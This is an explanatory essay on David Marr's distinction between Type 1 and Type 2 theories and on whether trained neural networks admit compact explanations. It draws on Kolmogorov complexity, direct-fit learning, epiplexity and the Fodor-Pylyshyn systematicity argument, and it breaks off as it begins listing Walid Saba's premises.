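# Type 1 and Type 2 systems: whether trained neural networks can be explained

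## Marr's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 theories

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose detailed behaviour nobody writes. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, over many examples until it can recognise faces, translate or hold a conversation. The engineers can read all these numbers but usually cannot explain how they produce a given answer. Researchers disagree about whether this inability is temporary or permanent. Some hold that a trained network has no description much shorter than itself, and others that it lacks the symbols that any explanation needs. Interpretability researchers, who try to interpret a network's internals, expect to find parts with recognisable functions. Deep learning theorists look for general laws of training, much as physicists looked for laws of heat.

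David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the terms Type 1 and Type 2 in 1977, when he asked what kind of result research on artificial intelligence (AI) could hope for. Roughly, a Type 1 theory states what a system computes and why, separately from any procedure for computing it. A Type 2 theory can only list many interacting processes, because nothing shorter describes what they do together. The distinction is unrelated to the one psychologists draw between fast and slow thinking, which has a similar name.

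### A theory and its algorithms

In "Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View", Marr (1977) split the solution of an information-processing problem into two parts. The first, which he called the theory of the computation, describes what the computation produces, why, and what basis it has in the physical world. The second is an algorithm, a particular procedure for getting from input to output.

Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which calculates how much of each frequency a signal, such as a recorded chord, contains. A mathematician can define the transform and prove theorems about it without mentioning any method of calculation. The Fast Fourier Transform calculates it through a sequence of arithmetic steps, while an optical apparatus gets the same result in parallel using coherent light. In the working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976)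 argued that the choice of method depends on the equipment available. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the Fast Fourier Transform, and someone with a laser and photographic plates will use the optical method. Whether a process runs serially or in parallel is therefore a fact about the algorithm and reveals nothing deep about the computation. When a faster version of the Fast Fourier Transform appeared in 1976, Marr remarked that it added nothing to the understanding of Fourier analysis.

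Marr cared about this split because once somebody has found the theory for a problem, nobody needs to find it again, so AI could progress as mathematics does. He called the theory of a problem that divides this way a Type 1 theory. He compared it to Noam Chomsky's account of grammatical competence, which leaves aside how a brain or machine would use the grammar.

Marr set only a loose standard for how much a Type 1 theory must contain. "Take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess, but he did not think it characterised the problem of playing chess. Exhaustive search would solve the game in principle, but it also fails to explain the pieces of computation that people use to play. Otherwise, he left the matter to the kind of judgement mathematicians use to decide whether a new theorem is substantial. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about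 whether they have a Type 1 theory of it.

Most students of cognitive science learn a later version, from "The Philosophy and the Approach", the opening chapter of Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. It distinguishes three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device: the computational theory, the representation and algorithm, and the hardware. For a supermarket cash register, the computational theory is the theory of addition, with an argument for why a till should add rather than, say, multiply. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately makes no difference, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Marr took these rules to single out addition, but cubing two prices, summing the cubes and taking the cube root also obeys all four. Arguments about why a system computes one thing and not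 another need to be tighter than they look. The second level covers the choice of Arabic numerals and the routine of carrying digits. The hardware is the till's wires and transistors or, for a child doing the same sum by the same routine, a brain and a pencil.

Marr held that these levels are only loosely coupled. In his own research, for example, the first algorithm he and Tomaso Poggio proposed for matching the images from the two eyes turned out not to be the one the brain uses. A second algorithm, based on the same theory of the computation, fitted the psychological evidence better.

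### Problems without a clean theory

Marr thought that many problems of biological information processing have a Type 1 theory, but he saw no reason why all of them should. Sometimes many processes solve a problem by acting at the same time, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". He called this situation a Type 2 theory and suggested protein folding as a candidate. *Mobile Sequencers* (2024) describes Type 2 theories as ones that do not decompose in a way that shows the nature of the problem separately from the nature of its solutions.

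In a footnote, Marr traced the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 theories to the fact that many physical influences are independent of one another. Electrical forces normally act independently of gravity, so a physicist can study each alone. This strategy fails when several influences matter at once and about equally. Because independence comes in degrees, Marr saw a spectrum of cases between the two types.

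Marr's own work on vision fell at several points between Type 1 and Type 2. His theory with Keith Nishihara, that the visual system describes three-dimensional shapes as something like stick figures, was clean at its core. But it would have been little more than speculation without a way to derive the stick figure from an image, which required processes for separating a figure from its background. Marr suspected that this separation was a mixture of subproblems rather than a single problem, and that it involved many kinds of knowledge. He thought researchers would have to work out the subproblems one by one, with each addition improving the performance of the whole.

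### Marr's cautions

Finding a Type 1 theory shows that one exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none does. Marr called this the principal difficulty in AI. A large, clumsy program that solves a problem adds to the difficulty, because the many small administrative decisions involved in writing any concrete program may hide the few crucial ones that would have pointed to the right decomposition of the problem. The program's author may then be unaware of the theory it contains.

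Marr held Type 2 theories to a harsh standard of performance, because a Type 2 theory may have no merit except that it works. A Type 1 theory, by contrast, has some value even before anybody builds a good implementation. Marr thought most of the famous early AI programs were either too simple to be interesting as Type 1 theories or very complex and yet too weak to take seriously as Type 2 theories. He allowed perhaps one exception, David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings. Waltz catalogued the junctions that edges and shadows can physically form, then required each edge to be of one type along its whole length, which often left only one possible interpretation of the drawing.

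Modern networks pass the test of performance, which no program of 1977 did, so Marr's harshest complaint no longer applies. The problem of buried decisions remains and is arguably worse, because no programmer made the small decisions in a trained network and so nobody can be asked about them.

Marr was just as worried about the opposite error, keeping a theory because it is clean. His example was visual texture, the look of a patch of pebbles or leaves. The psychologist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in their first- or second-order statistics, meaning the brightness of single points or how the brightness of pairs of points is related. The proposal was concise and fitted much of the data. Marr's rival account was an untidy collection of processes that group the elements of an image, some with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical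 or horizontal arrangements, and he called it a clear example of a Type 2 theory. Julesz had already found textures with different second-order statistics that people could not tell apart, so his statistics were at best an incomplete guide to what people see. Marr went further and warned that a theory may very often predict performance correctly even though the true explanation is quite different in nature.

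Later events partly support him. In 1978, Julesz and his colleagues produced the decisive counterexamples, pairs of textures that observers distinguished easily although their statistics were identical up to the second and even the third order (Movshon and Simoncelli, 2015, *Representation of naturalistic image structure in the primate visual cortex*). These contradicted the theory outright, whereas the earlier finding had only shown a gap in it. Julesz gave up the statistical approach.

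The untidy list was not the final answer either. Movshon and Simoncelli argue that Julesz had the right idea but measured the wrong quantities. A later model measures how the responses of simple simulated nerve cells, tuned to edges of various orientations and sizes, vary together across an image, rather than the statistics of raw image points. Javier Portilla and Simoncelli tested this in 2000 by adjusting random noise until the model's measurements matched those of a photographed texture. The resulting images looked like the originals. Movshon and Simoncelli report that in recordings from macaques, 103 cells in the visual area V2 responded more strongly on average to such synthetic textures than to noise with the same frequency content, while 102 cells in V1, the area before it, showed little difference.

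This theory probably belongs somewhere in the middle of Marr's spectrum between Type 1 and Type 2. It is far shorter than a list of special-purpose processes, but it depends on details of the visual system's hardware and includes no proof that these are the statistics a visual system ought to measure. The episode is a warning for attempts to explain networks, because a compact theory can fail just because it uses the wrong variables, and its failure is then poor evidence that no compact theory exists.

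Marr suggested that English syntax might also have only a Type 2 theory, with its rules resembling wired-in conventions for expressing thought as a string of words. An abstract grammar would then only approximate what happens in the head, much as Julesz's statistics only approximated texture vision. Syntax would still be worth studying, because at some stage in implementing a set of processes, the constraints of the machine that runs them begin to shape the result, and a researcher can learn about the machine from the details. Marr added that one can often explore such details only by building the system. Still, he advised researchers to work for the time being on problems that probably had Type 1 solutions.

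### What a trained network is

Marr had to infer the workings of a brain from the outside. With an artificial network the situation is almost the reverse, because we know what goes into it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists everything that does: an architecture, a dataset, a task, and a learning rule.

The architecture is a long chain of simple mathematical operations. A network first turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (commonly replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results on. The weights stay the same from one input to the next and hold what the network has learned. The network computes the intermediate results, called activations, anew for each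 input.

Training sets the weights. They start out random. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs fall short of the task. Calculus then gives the gradient of the loss, which indicates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The learning rule in its simplest form is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient,

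where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this a great many times.

An experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, so the common phrase "black box" is partly misleading. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Someone can have the complete calculation and still not learn why the network gave a certain answer.

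Marr's levels fit trained neural networks awkwardly. Marr complained in 1982 that for far too long people had treated a heuristic program for carrying out a task as a theory of the task. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, turns this complaint against Marr's own framework. One could plausibly place recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into later steps, at the computational, algorithmic or implementational level, and Pillow doubts that arguing over the choice is useful. In deep learning, the architecture and the learning rule often determine what a network can compute, so the levels are not as separate as they are in a cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) is more favorable to Marr's framework but acknowledges that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

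In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Marr's former collaborator Poggio (2012) added learning as a level above computation. He argued that people who know how to make a machine learn an ability can reproduce it without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using. He reported that some researchers consider that a sufficient explanation, but he thought full understanding needed every level. In remarks at the end of the paper, his colleague Joel Leibo said he could not see how anyone would give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning. Another colleague, Nishihara, suggested that learning is better seen as a separate subject with its own theory, algorithms and mechanisms.

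Nishihara's suggestion seems the more useful one for trained networks, because it separates explaining the training procedure from explaining the finished network. The training procedure has at least the beginnings of a Type 1 theory, since its stated goal is to lower the loss and there is a mathematical reason why small steps against the gradient do so. This is not a theory of what the finished network does. "Predict the next word" is the goal in the basic training of a language model, but as a theory of the model it is about as informative as "take the opponent's king" is as a theory of chess. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a similar argument against a theory in the psychology of language built on surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context. By Marr's standard, a computational theory must give the goal of a computation, the reason the goal suits the system,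 and the logic of the strategy for reaching it. Estimating a quantity without a hypothesis about the structure of what the system computes provides very little of this.

### Semantic and structural explanation

People who set out to explain a network tend to want one of two things. A semantic explanation says what the parts of the system stand for and how its output follows from those meanings. For a network that labels photographs it might run: these activations indicate wheels, those indicate windows, and the weights that follow combine the two into the answer "car". A blog post at Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, sets the bar high. To explain an output, on this view, is to trace the computation backwards and account for every step in terms of the original inputs, with the help of a "semantic map" of the kind that symbolic programs keep and that, according to the post, networks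 lack. (The word has another use nearby. As McClamrock (1991) notes in *Marr's Three Levels*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called the top one of the three levels "semantic".)

A structural explanation appeals to general facts about architecture, training, statistics or geometry and assigns no meanings to parts. An example would be a formula that predicts how fast the loss falls as networks grow. Marr illustrated this type with an example from physics, where nobody describes the temperature and pressure of a gas by writing an equation for each particle. Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics" of this sort. They expect it to relate to interpretability research as physics does to biology, each helping the other.

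Neither kind of explanation corresponds to one of Marr's types. If an interpretability team found a million meaningful parts in a network, and every one mattered to its behaviour, the explanation would be semantic but still a Type 2 theory. A law of training may fit on one line without helping to explain why the network got a particular question wrong.

### Three claims under one label

Marr classified theories of problems. A forum post, *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems*, uses the phrase "Type 2 problems", which is a harmless change. Calling a trained network a Type 2 system is a bigger change, because a network is one particular solution to a problem. The Fourier transform, for example, has a Type 1 theory whatever device computes it. If a network trained to compute the transform did so through a hopeless tangle of steps, the tangle would be a fact about the network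 and would not change the theory of the transform.

Calling a network Type 2 may mean any of three things. The first is that the problem itself has no compact theory. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation, which is close to this claim. If they are right, the difficulty applies to every system that does the same things, including brains, and the evidence for it would come from studying the task.

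The claim may instead be that the particular network has no compact description, meaning one that is much shorter than the full list of weights but still reproduces the behaviour to a stated accuracy. The evidence then has to come from that network, and a second network trained differently on the same task might have a compact description.

The claim may instead be about what people can understand. A short description might exist but use concepts that no human could master, or it might be short only compared with billions of weights and still be too long for anyone to read. Evidence on this point has to involve people trying to understand something.

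Writers often conflate separate claims about whether networks can be explained. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of human-readable rules can fully capture what is valuable in large language models (LLMs). This claim is about trained networks, but it also depends on what people can read, so it is compatible with a compact description in some other form. The commentary *On AI "Black Boxes"* moves from the idea that nobody can predict a complex system without doing the same work as the system to the suspicion that networks will remain incomprehensible to human reason. The second idea does not follow from the first. For example, a child can learn the rules of the Game of Life, a mathematical toy in which cells on a grid switch on and off, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

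The claims are partly related. If a problem has no short solution of any kind, then no network that solves it well has a compact description, because the description would itself be a short solution. Marr's idea of a problem without a Type 1 theory is weaker, because such a problem could still be solved by a short program that works for reasons nobody can state. Addition does have a short solution, which compactly describes the outputs of any network that adds perfectly, however messy the network's inner steps are. A claim about the network therefore has to specify whether a description must match only the outputs or the steps as well. A short description in concepts that no human could learn would refute the claim about the network but not the claim about people.

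## The view that a trained network has no shorter description

A few screens of code can define a network that recognises objects or plays the board game Go, and students learn to understand that code in an ordinary course. Training then sets millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they knew nobody who felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, or why it picks one Go move over another.

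The two neuroscientists, who also work on machine learning, explained this with two premises. The first is that understanding has so far required a compact description. The second is that a network as good as people at a broad range of tasks probably has none. They spend most of their paper defending the second premise, although the first is weaker.

### From tic-tac-toe to balloons

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. One can rank these rules by importance, and after the third there is nothing left to learn. Go allows more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ games. Counting only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 reasonable choices at each, gives 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and a rule that eliminates half of these still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Nobody knows how many rules a player would need to be unbeatable at Go. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules have a heavy tail,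 meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still hold a lot of information about how to play better.

The number of possible games is weak evidence for this. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Adding heaps can make the number of possible games as large as one likes, but a single rule wins from every winnable position. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that each column has an even number of ones. Better evidence about Go is that people have long tried to distil it into instructional books and, in Lillicrap and Kording's judgment, have largely failed.

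A system that can do most of what people do should be even harder to compress, since playing Go and recognising objects are among the things people can do. Engineers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to read. Even networks that only recognise handwritten digits were hard to convert into a readable form. Rougher approximations are always possible, but in complex domains they tend to perform badly. If an approximation of a strong Go player plays weak Go, it doesn't explain why the original plays well.

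Lillicrap and Kording argue that the description has to be so long mostly because the world is complicated. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and they know similarly arbitrary facts about each. Where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads, they expect good compact models. For everything else, they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn.

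### The claim in bits

Information theory offers a way to state this precisely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a network f as a simpler function g that approximates it, and asks how short g can be for a given error ε. In slightly different notation from Rao's:

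K_ε(f) = the smallest K(g) among all functions g with error(f, g) ≤ ε.

The error may be an average over the inputs that occur in practice or the worst case over all inputs. When ε is zero under the worst-case measure, g has to match f everywhere, so the required length is K(f). Allowing more error can shorten the explanation but never lengthen it. The view that a network has no shorter description is then the claim that K_ε(f) stays near the size of the full list of weights until ε is large enough to ruin the network's performance.

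Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the network must disagree with it on some inputs. This follows almost at once from the definition, because an explanation that never disagreed would be another program for f. The proof leaves open how much smaller K(f) is than the length of the list of weights, which is the point in dispute. Rao also gives bounds for functions whose output changes gradually with their input, in which the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If we divide each dimension into ten steps, two dimensions give 100 cells to describe, but the 100,000 or so numbers in a small photograph give 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Image networks work with millions of weights, so the functions they compute must be far from the hardest of this kind, and we learn little about them from the bound.

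A small calculation shows how a heavy tail affects K_ε. Suppose that a task consists of separate kinds of case, each needing its own rule, and that each rule takes 100 bits to write down. An explanation that lacks the rule for a case gets that case wrong. In a light-tailed task, the most common rule covers half of all cases, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. In a heavy-tailed task, there are a million rules, and each rule's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth rule applies a hundredth as often as the first.

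| Error allowed | Rules needed, light tail | Rules needed, heavy tail | Length, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | about 750 | 75,000 bits |
| 20% | 3 | about 56,000 | 5.6 million bits |
| 10% | 4 | about 237,000 | 24 million bits |
| 1% | 7 | about 866,000 | 87 million bits |

Cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes three more rules in the light-tailed task and about 629,000 more in the heavy-tailed one. A few pages of rules would handle half of the heavy-tailed cases and might look like the start of an understanding, but each further tenfold increase in length raises coverage by only about 16 percentage points.

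The example assumes that no rule follows from the others. If a short formula generated all million rules, the formula would be the explanation. Whether real tasks resemble the heavy-tailed case is therefore an empirical question, and there is decent evidence that factual knowledge does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. A heavy tail of facts would produce much the same pattern.

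### Direct fit, irreducible computation and complex systems

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Direct-fit to nature* without counting bits. They argue that a network with a great many weights, trained on a dense enough sample of examples, does not need underlying rules to handle new cases. It can interpolate, which means placing a new case among similar ones from its training. They call this way of learning "direct fit".

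To illustrate this, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a regular up-and-down curve, using only inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did, although the formula has only one adjustable number. It failed outside that range, and Hasson and colleagues conclude that it had not learned the rule. An investigator might find something like a sine wave inside the network, but only because the experimenters had put one into the data. The experimenters then extended the sine wave on both sides with an arbitrary curve and retrained the same network over the wider range. It fitted the whole curve.

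The first of these experiments also counts against the idea that a large network must have a long description. Between −5 and 5, the sine formula describes this network's outputs to within a small error, just as addition describes the outputs of any network that adds perfectly. A network that fits the arbitrary curve has no such formula, because the curve itself has none. Here, the length of the shortest description of a network's behaviour seems to depend on what the network learned rather than on how many weights it has, as the balloon argument also implies. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* extends the direct-fit view to animals, and its simulations suggest that direct fitting is a viable way to learn to see.

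In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram trained systems much simpler than neural networks so that he could look at every step. One kind is a grid of black and white cells in which each row follows from the row above, and each position uses one of two simple rules to set its colour. Training switches the rule at one random position at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. The goal was a pattern that lasts exactly 50 rows. Training found many different solutions, most of which looked like a jumble that happened to work. It normally missed a simple solution that Wolfram could construct by hand, which uses the second rule at just one well-chosen position.

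Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running every step. He thinks training finds such processes because they are plentiful and varied, and some happen to do what is wanted. If he is right, we could follow every step of a trained network and confirm that it works, but in general there would be no higher-level explanation of why it works.

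Wolfram's evidence is suggestive at best, because he did not prove that the grids were irreducible, and his judgement that they lack a mechanism rests largely on how they look. His results also depend on the training method. When he started from a uniform grid and made the single best change at each step instead of random changes, he got what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to the survival task. This method is closer to how engineers train real networks, but it got stuck on another task, learning a numerical function. Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility where simple laws hold, though he leaves open whether those pockets concern anything we care about.

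For a small logical function, Wolfram compared the smallest possible grids with one he had built by standard engineering methods. The engineered grid was considerably larger, but one could follow it with a diagram. The smallest grids had no obvious structure. So even if somebody found the shortest description of a network, it might be harder to understand than a longer one.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise attempts to explain networks through individual neurons and circuits. They regard advanced networks as complex systems, with countless weak connections among huge numbers of parts, and note that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might take up a kilobyte, or about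 a paragraph. If such a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, nobody would have needed so large a model. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

They also raise a safety concern, that compression tends to discard rare cases, which are often where the risks are. In the heavy-tailed example, a description with 20% error is about fifteen times shorter than one with 1% error, and the rules it leaves out are all for uncommon situations.

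The comparison between a terabyte and a kilobyte is less persuasive because it ignores the sizes in between, which span a factor of a billion. People master textbooks and manuals of around a megabyte, and teams maintain programs that no single member could hold in mind. An explanation also does not need to cover everything at once, since Rao shows that an account of a network's behaviour in a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than an account of the whole and still be accurate within that region. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour explanation at a higher level, through patterns of activity across many neurons, so they reject only one kind of explanation.

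### Why failed compression proves little

Much of the case so far rests on failed attempts to find a shorter description. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so there is no way to check whether people stopped looking too early. Trying to prove that no shorter description exists is hardly more promising. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a limit L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string of bits has complexity greater than L, even though almost all long strings do.

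The reason is a version of an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be named in under twenty words". Suppose that a sound system could prove, for some very large L, that a particular string has complexity above L. A computer could then search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some string has complexity above L, and print that string. The search program is short, since apart from some fixed instructions it only has to contain the number L. It would therefore print a string that supposedly has no program that short, which is a contradiction. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit on L is typically no more than a few thousand bits, far below the terabytes of a frontier model. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers might look for a proof that some networks are impossible to understand, but it is impossible to prove that a given large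 network has no description under, say, a megabyte.

Data can also look patternless and still have a short description. Cryptographic generators stretch a short secret key, or seed, into a long stream of digits. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that no feasible test can distinguish the stream from random digits. The arbitrary curve in the experiment by Hasson and colleagues may also have a short description. They produced it with a random-walk algorithm, and if the computer used a seeded generator, as computers usually do, a few lines of code and the seed describe the whole curve.

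Go is the hardest case for this view. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess, learned without human games, using only the rules and a training algorithm. Finzi and colleagues point out that both are simple to describe. The resulting network is large, but in principle anyone with the rules, the training code and the random seed could regenerate it, so by Kolmogorov's measure a superhuman Go network does have a short description. This doesn't work for a network trained on photographs, because the description would have to include the photographs.

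Nobody would accept AlphaZero's training code as an explanation of its moves, and running it takes thousands of hours on specialised processors. Holders of the view can fairly reply that by a "shorter description" they meant one that also runs in a reasonable time. Chaitin's theorem does not apply to such descriptions, because with a time limit on each program, a computer could in principle try every short one, though the search would be infeasible in practice. The claim therefore survives as a conjecture about what limited reasoners can do.

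Attempts to compress networks have had some success. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, Lindsay (2020) replied to Lillicrap and Kording that more condensed descriptions seem possible. She cited a training method that produces equally good networks with a fraction of the usual weights, and a finding that researchers could guess as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to the length of the shortest description. But a twentyfold reduction in a network with 140 million weights still leaves seven million, which is too many for anyone to read. Lindsay also conceded that the dataset is one "undeniably non-compact" component, and wondered whether summary statistics might replace it.

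### The telephone directory

The source of a network's content gives a better argument for incompressibility than failed attempts to compress it. Short programs are scarce, so fewer than one in a million strings of coin flips can be shortened by even 20 bits. If what a network stores comes from a source as haphazard as coin flips, it is almost certainly incompressible, and nobody has to prove anything about the particular network. The balloon argument works best when read this way. We can suppose that it is right and that most of what a capable network stores comes from such a source.

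A telephone directory is another example. Suppose a city has a million subscribers whose seven-digit numbers were assigned at random. Each number takes about 23 bits, so the numbers alone take up 2.9 megabytes and can't be compressed much further. Yet we understand the directory completely while knowing only a few of its entries, because the names are in alphabetical order and a reader finds the name and reads off the number. The premise that understanding requires a compact description of the whole is therefore false. We need only a compact description of the procedure and a general idea of what the entries are.

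Information theorists similarly split a description into a model and the details the model leaves open. For the directory, the model is a sentence or two and the details are everything else. One cannot tell from the total length how the bits divide between the two. To show that a network is incomprehensible, one would have to show that its procedure is long, and a large stock of facts about balloons does not show this.

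Li provides some evidence that language models do divide in this way. An organisation's founding year cannot be worked out from general knowledge, and storing it takes about 9 bits even when the plausible range is known. Studies that Li cites estimate that networks can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. If better engineering could compress such facts, newer models should answer more of Li's questions than older models of the same size. Across 100 models, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if facts had followed the trend for general skills. Li reports that on standard tests of those skills, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion.

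Facts therefore seem hard to compress while skills do not, and many of the weights older models used for skills were apparently unnecessary. This fits the directory picture, although Li deliberately chose questions whose answers nobody could derive, and the analysis assumes a particular division of weights among facts, skills and language. Seven billion weights is also a far longer description than the sentence or two needed to explain alphabetical order.

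### Where the comparison with a directory breaks down

Unlike a directory, which is useless for a name it doesn't list, a trained network routinely handles new cases. Hasson and colleagues describe FaceNet, a network with 140 million weights that engineers trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. It reduces the 145,200 numbers in a photograph to 128, so that pictures of the same person get similar numbers, and it does this well even for people who were not in the training set. Comparing two sets of 128 numbers is as simple as looking up a name, but producing them is hard, and nobody has a short account of how the network does it.

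The entries in a directory are also separate, so a clerk can correct one without changing the others. In a network, as Hasson and colleagues note, each feature of the world is typically spread over many units, and each unit helps to represent many features. If this mixing is thorough, a description may divide the network into a procedure and entries that cannot be separated in the network itself.

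Hasson and colleagues call networks "glass boxes" and think we find them opaque only because we insist on human-readable rules. They draw a comparison with evolution, where a few simple principles account for an immense variety of organisms and nobody objects that the organisms do not reduce to a short list of motifs. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since biologists can explain how particular hearts and eyes work as well as the general theory.

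The most serious reply to the directory objection comes from Go. Its rules fit on a page and contain no facts about anything else, so AlphaZero's weights cannot be a list of oddities copied from the world. Finzi and colleagues argue that a reasoner with limited computing time has to learn many consequences of simple rules because it cannot work them all out afresh. They define a quantity called epiplexity to measure how much it has to learn. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the program and the details it leaves open. Epiplexity is the length of that program alone.

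The researchers estimated epiplexity for cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so a rule takes 8 bits to specify. The researchers ran several rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything they could. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the outcome were noise. With rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. An 8-bit rule had produced a great deal of structure for a limited learner to pick up, without any haphazard facts about the world.

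If Go is like rule 54, a good Go network may need a long procedure, not just a long list of entries, and the comparison with a directory fails. How long the procedure must be is still uncertain, because the estimates come from training particular networks and a better method might find a shorter one. Assuming that secure cryptography is possible, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. They acknowledge that this very slow growth falls far short of the amount that some natural data appear to contain.

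A long procedure may also have parts that people can describe. Finzi and colleagues give the example of the Game of Life, where an observer without time to simulate every cell can learn which kinds of moving objects emerge and how each behaves. A catalogue of these objects is much longer than the rules of the game, but a person can learn and use it. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that somebody might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks that is good enough to build them directly, without training.

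## The view that networks lack the symbols that explanation needs

People can explain a long procedure if they can describe its parts. Some critics reply that a neural network has no parts with meanings of their own, so an investigator has nothing to describe. They usually rely on *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not ask whether networks can be explained, and their argument needs further premises to bear on that question.

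### What a part is

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that anyone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book could easily understand one sentence without the other, since one can memorise any entry on its own. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

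They explain it by saying that both sentences consist of the same parts, "John", "loves" and "the girl", and that each part contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs. (Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket".) Linguists call such a part a constituent. If thoughts are systematic for the same reason, the head must contain constituents too, and thought processes must respond to them.

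Two simple machines show the contrast between symbol systems and networks. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it also writes P. One rule covers "A and B", "C and D" and longer expressions of the same form. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". It reaches the same conclusion, but the "A and B" node does not contain the "A" node. Only the label has "A" as a part, and the network would run the same way with the labels erased. It needs another connection to get from "C and D" to "C", and it could have either connection without the other.

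Spreading a thought over many units does not obviously help. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on one unit for John as subject, one for loving, and one for Mary as object. If it also represents "Bill hates Sally", six units are on. The same six would be on if it represented "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary". A unit for "John as the one who loves Mary" would remove the confusion, but then the network would need roughly as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that the number of well-formed twenty-word English sentences is of the same order as the number of seconds in the history of the universe.

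They accepted that a network can have constituents, since an engineer can wire one up to work as an ordinary symbol-processing computer, and they thought the brain might be such a network. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Networks that only associate unstructured items cannot account for much of thought, and networks that process structured symbols merely implement the older theory.

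### The proposal to concede defeat

The AI researcher Walid Saba turned this into an argument about explanation in a Communications of the ACM post that describes explaining a decision as "inference in reverse". He took the phrase "concede defeat" from a 2020 paper by Kieran Browne and Ben Swift, who wrote that researchers must either extract the meanings presumed to exist in a network's hidden layers or give up. Saba recommends giving up, on three premises:

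1. There is no explanation without semantics.
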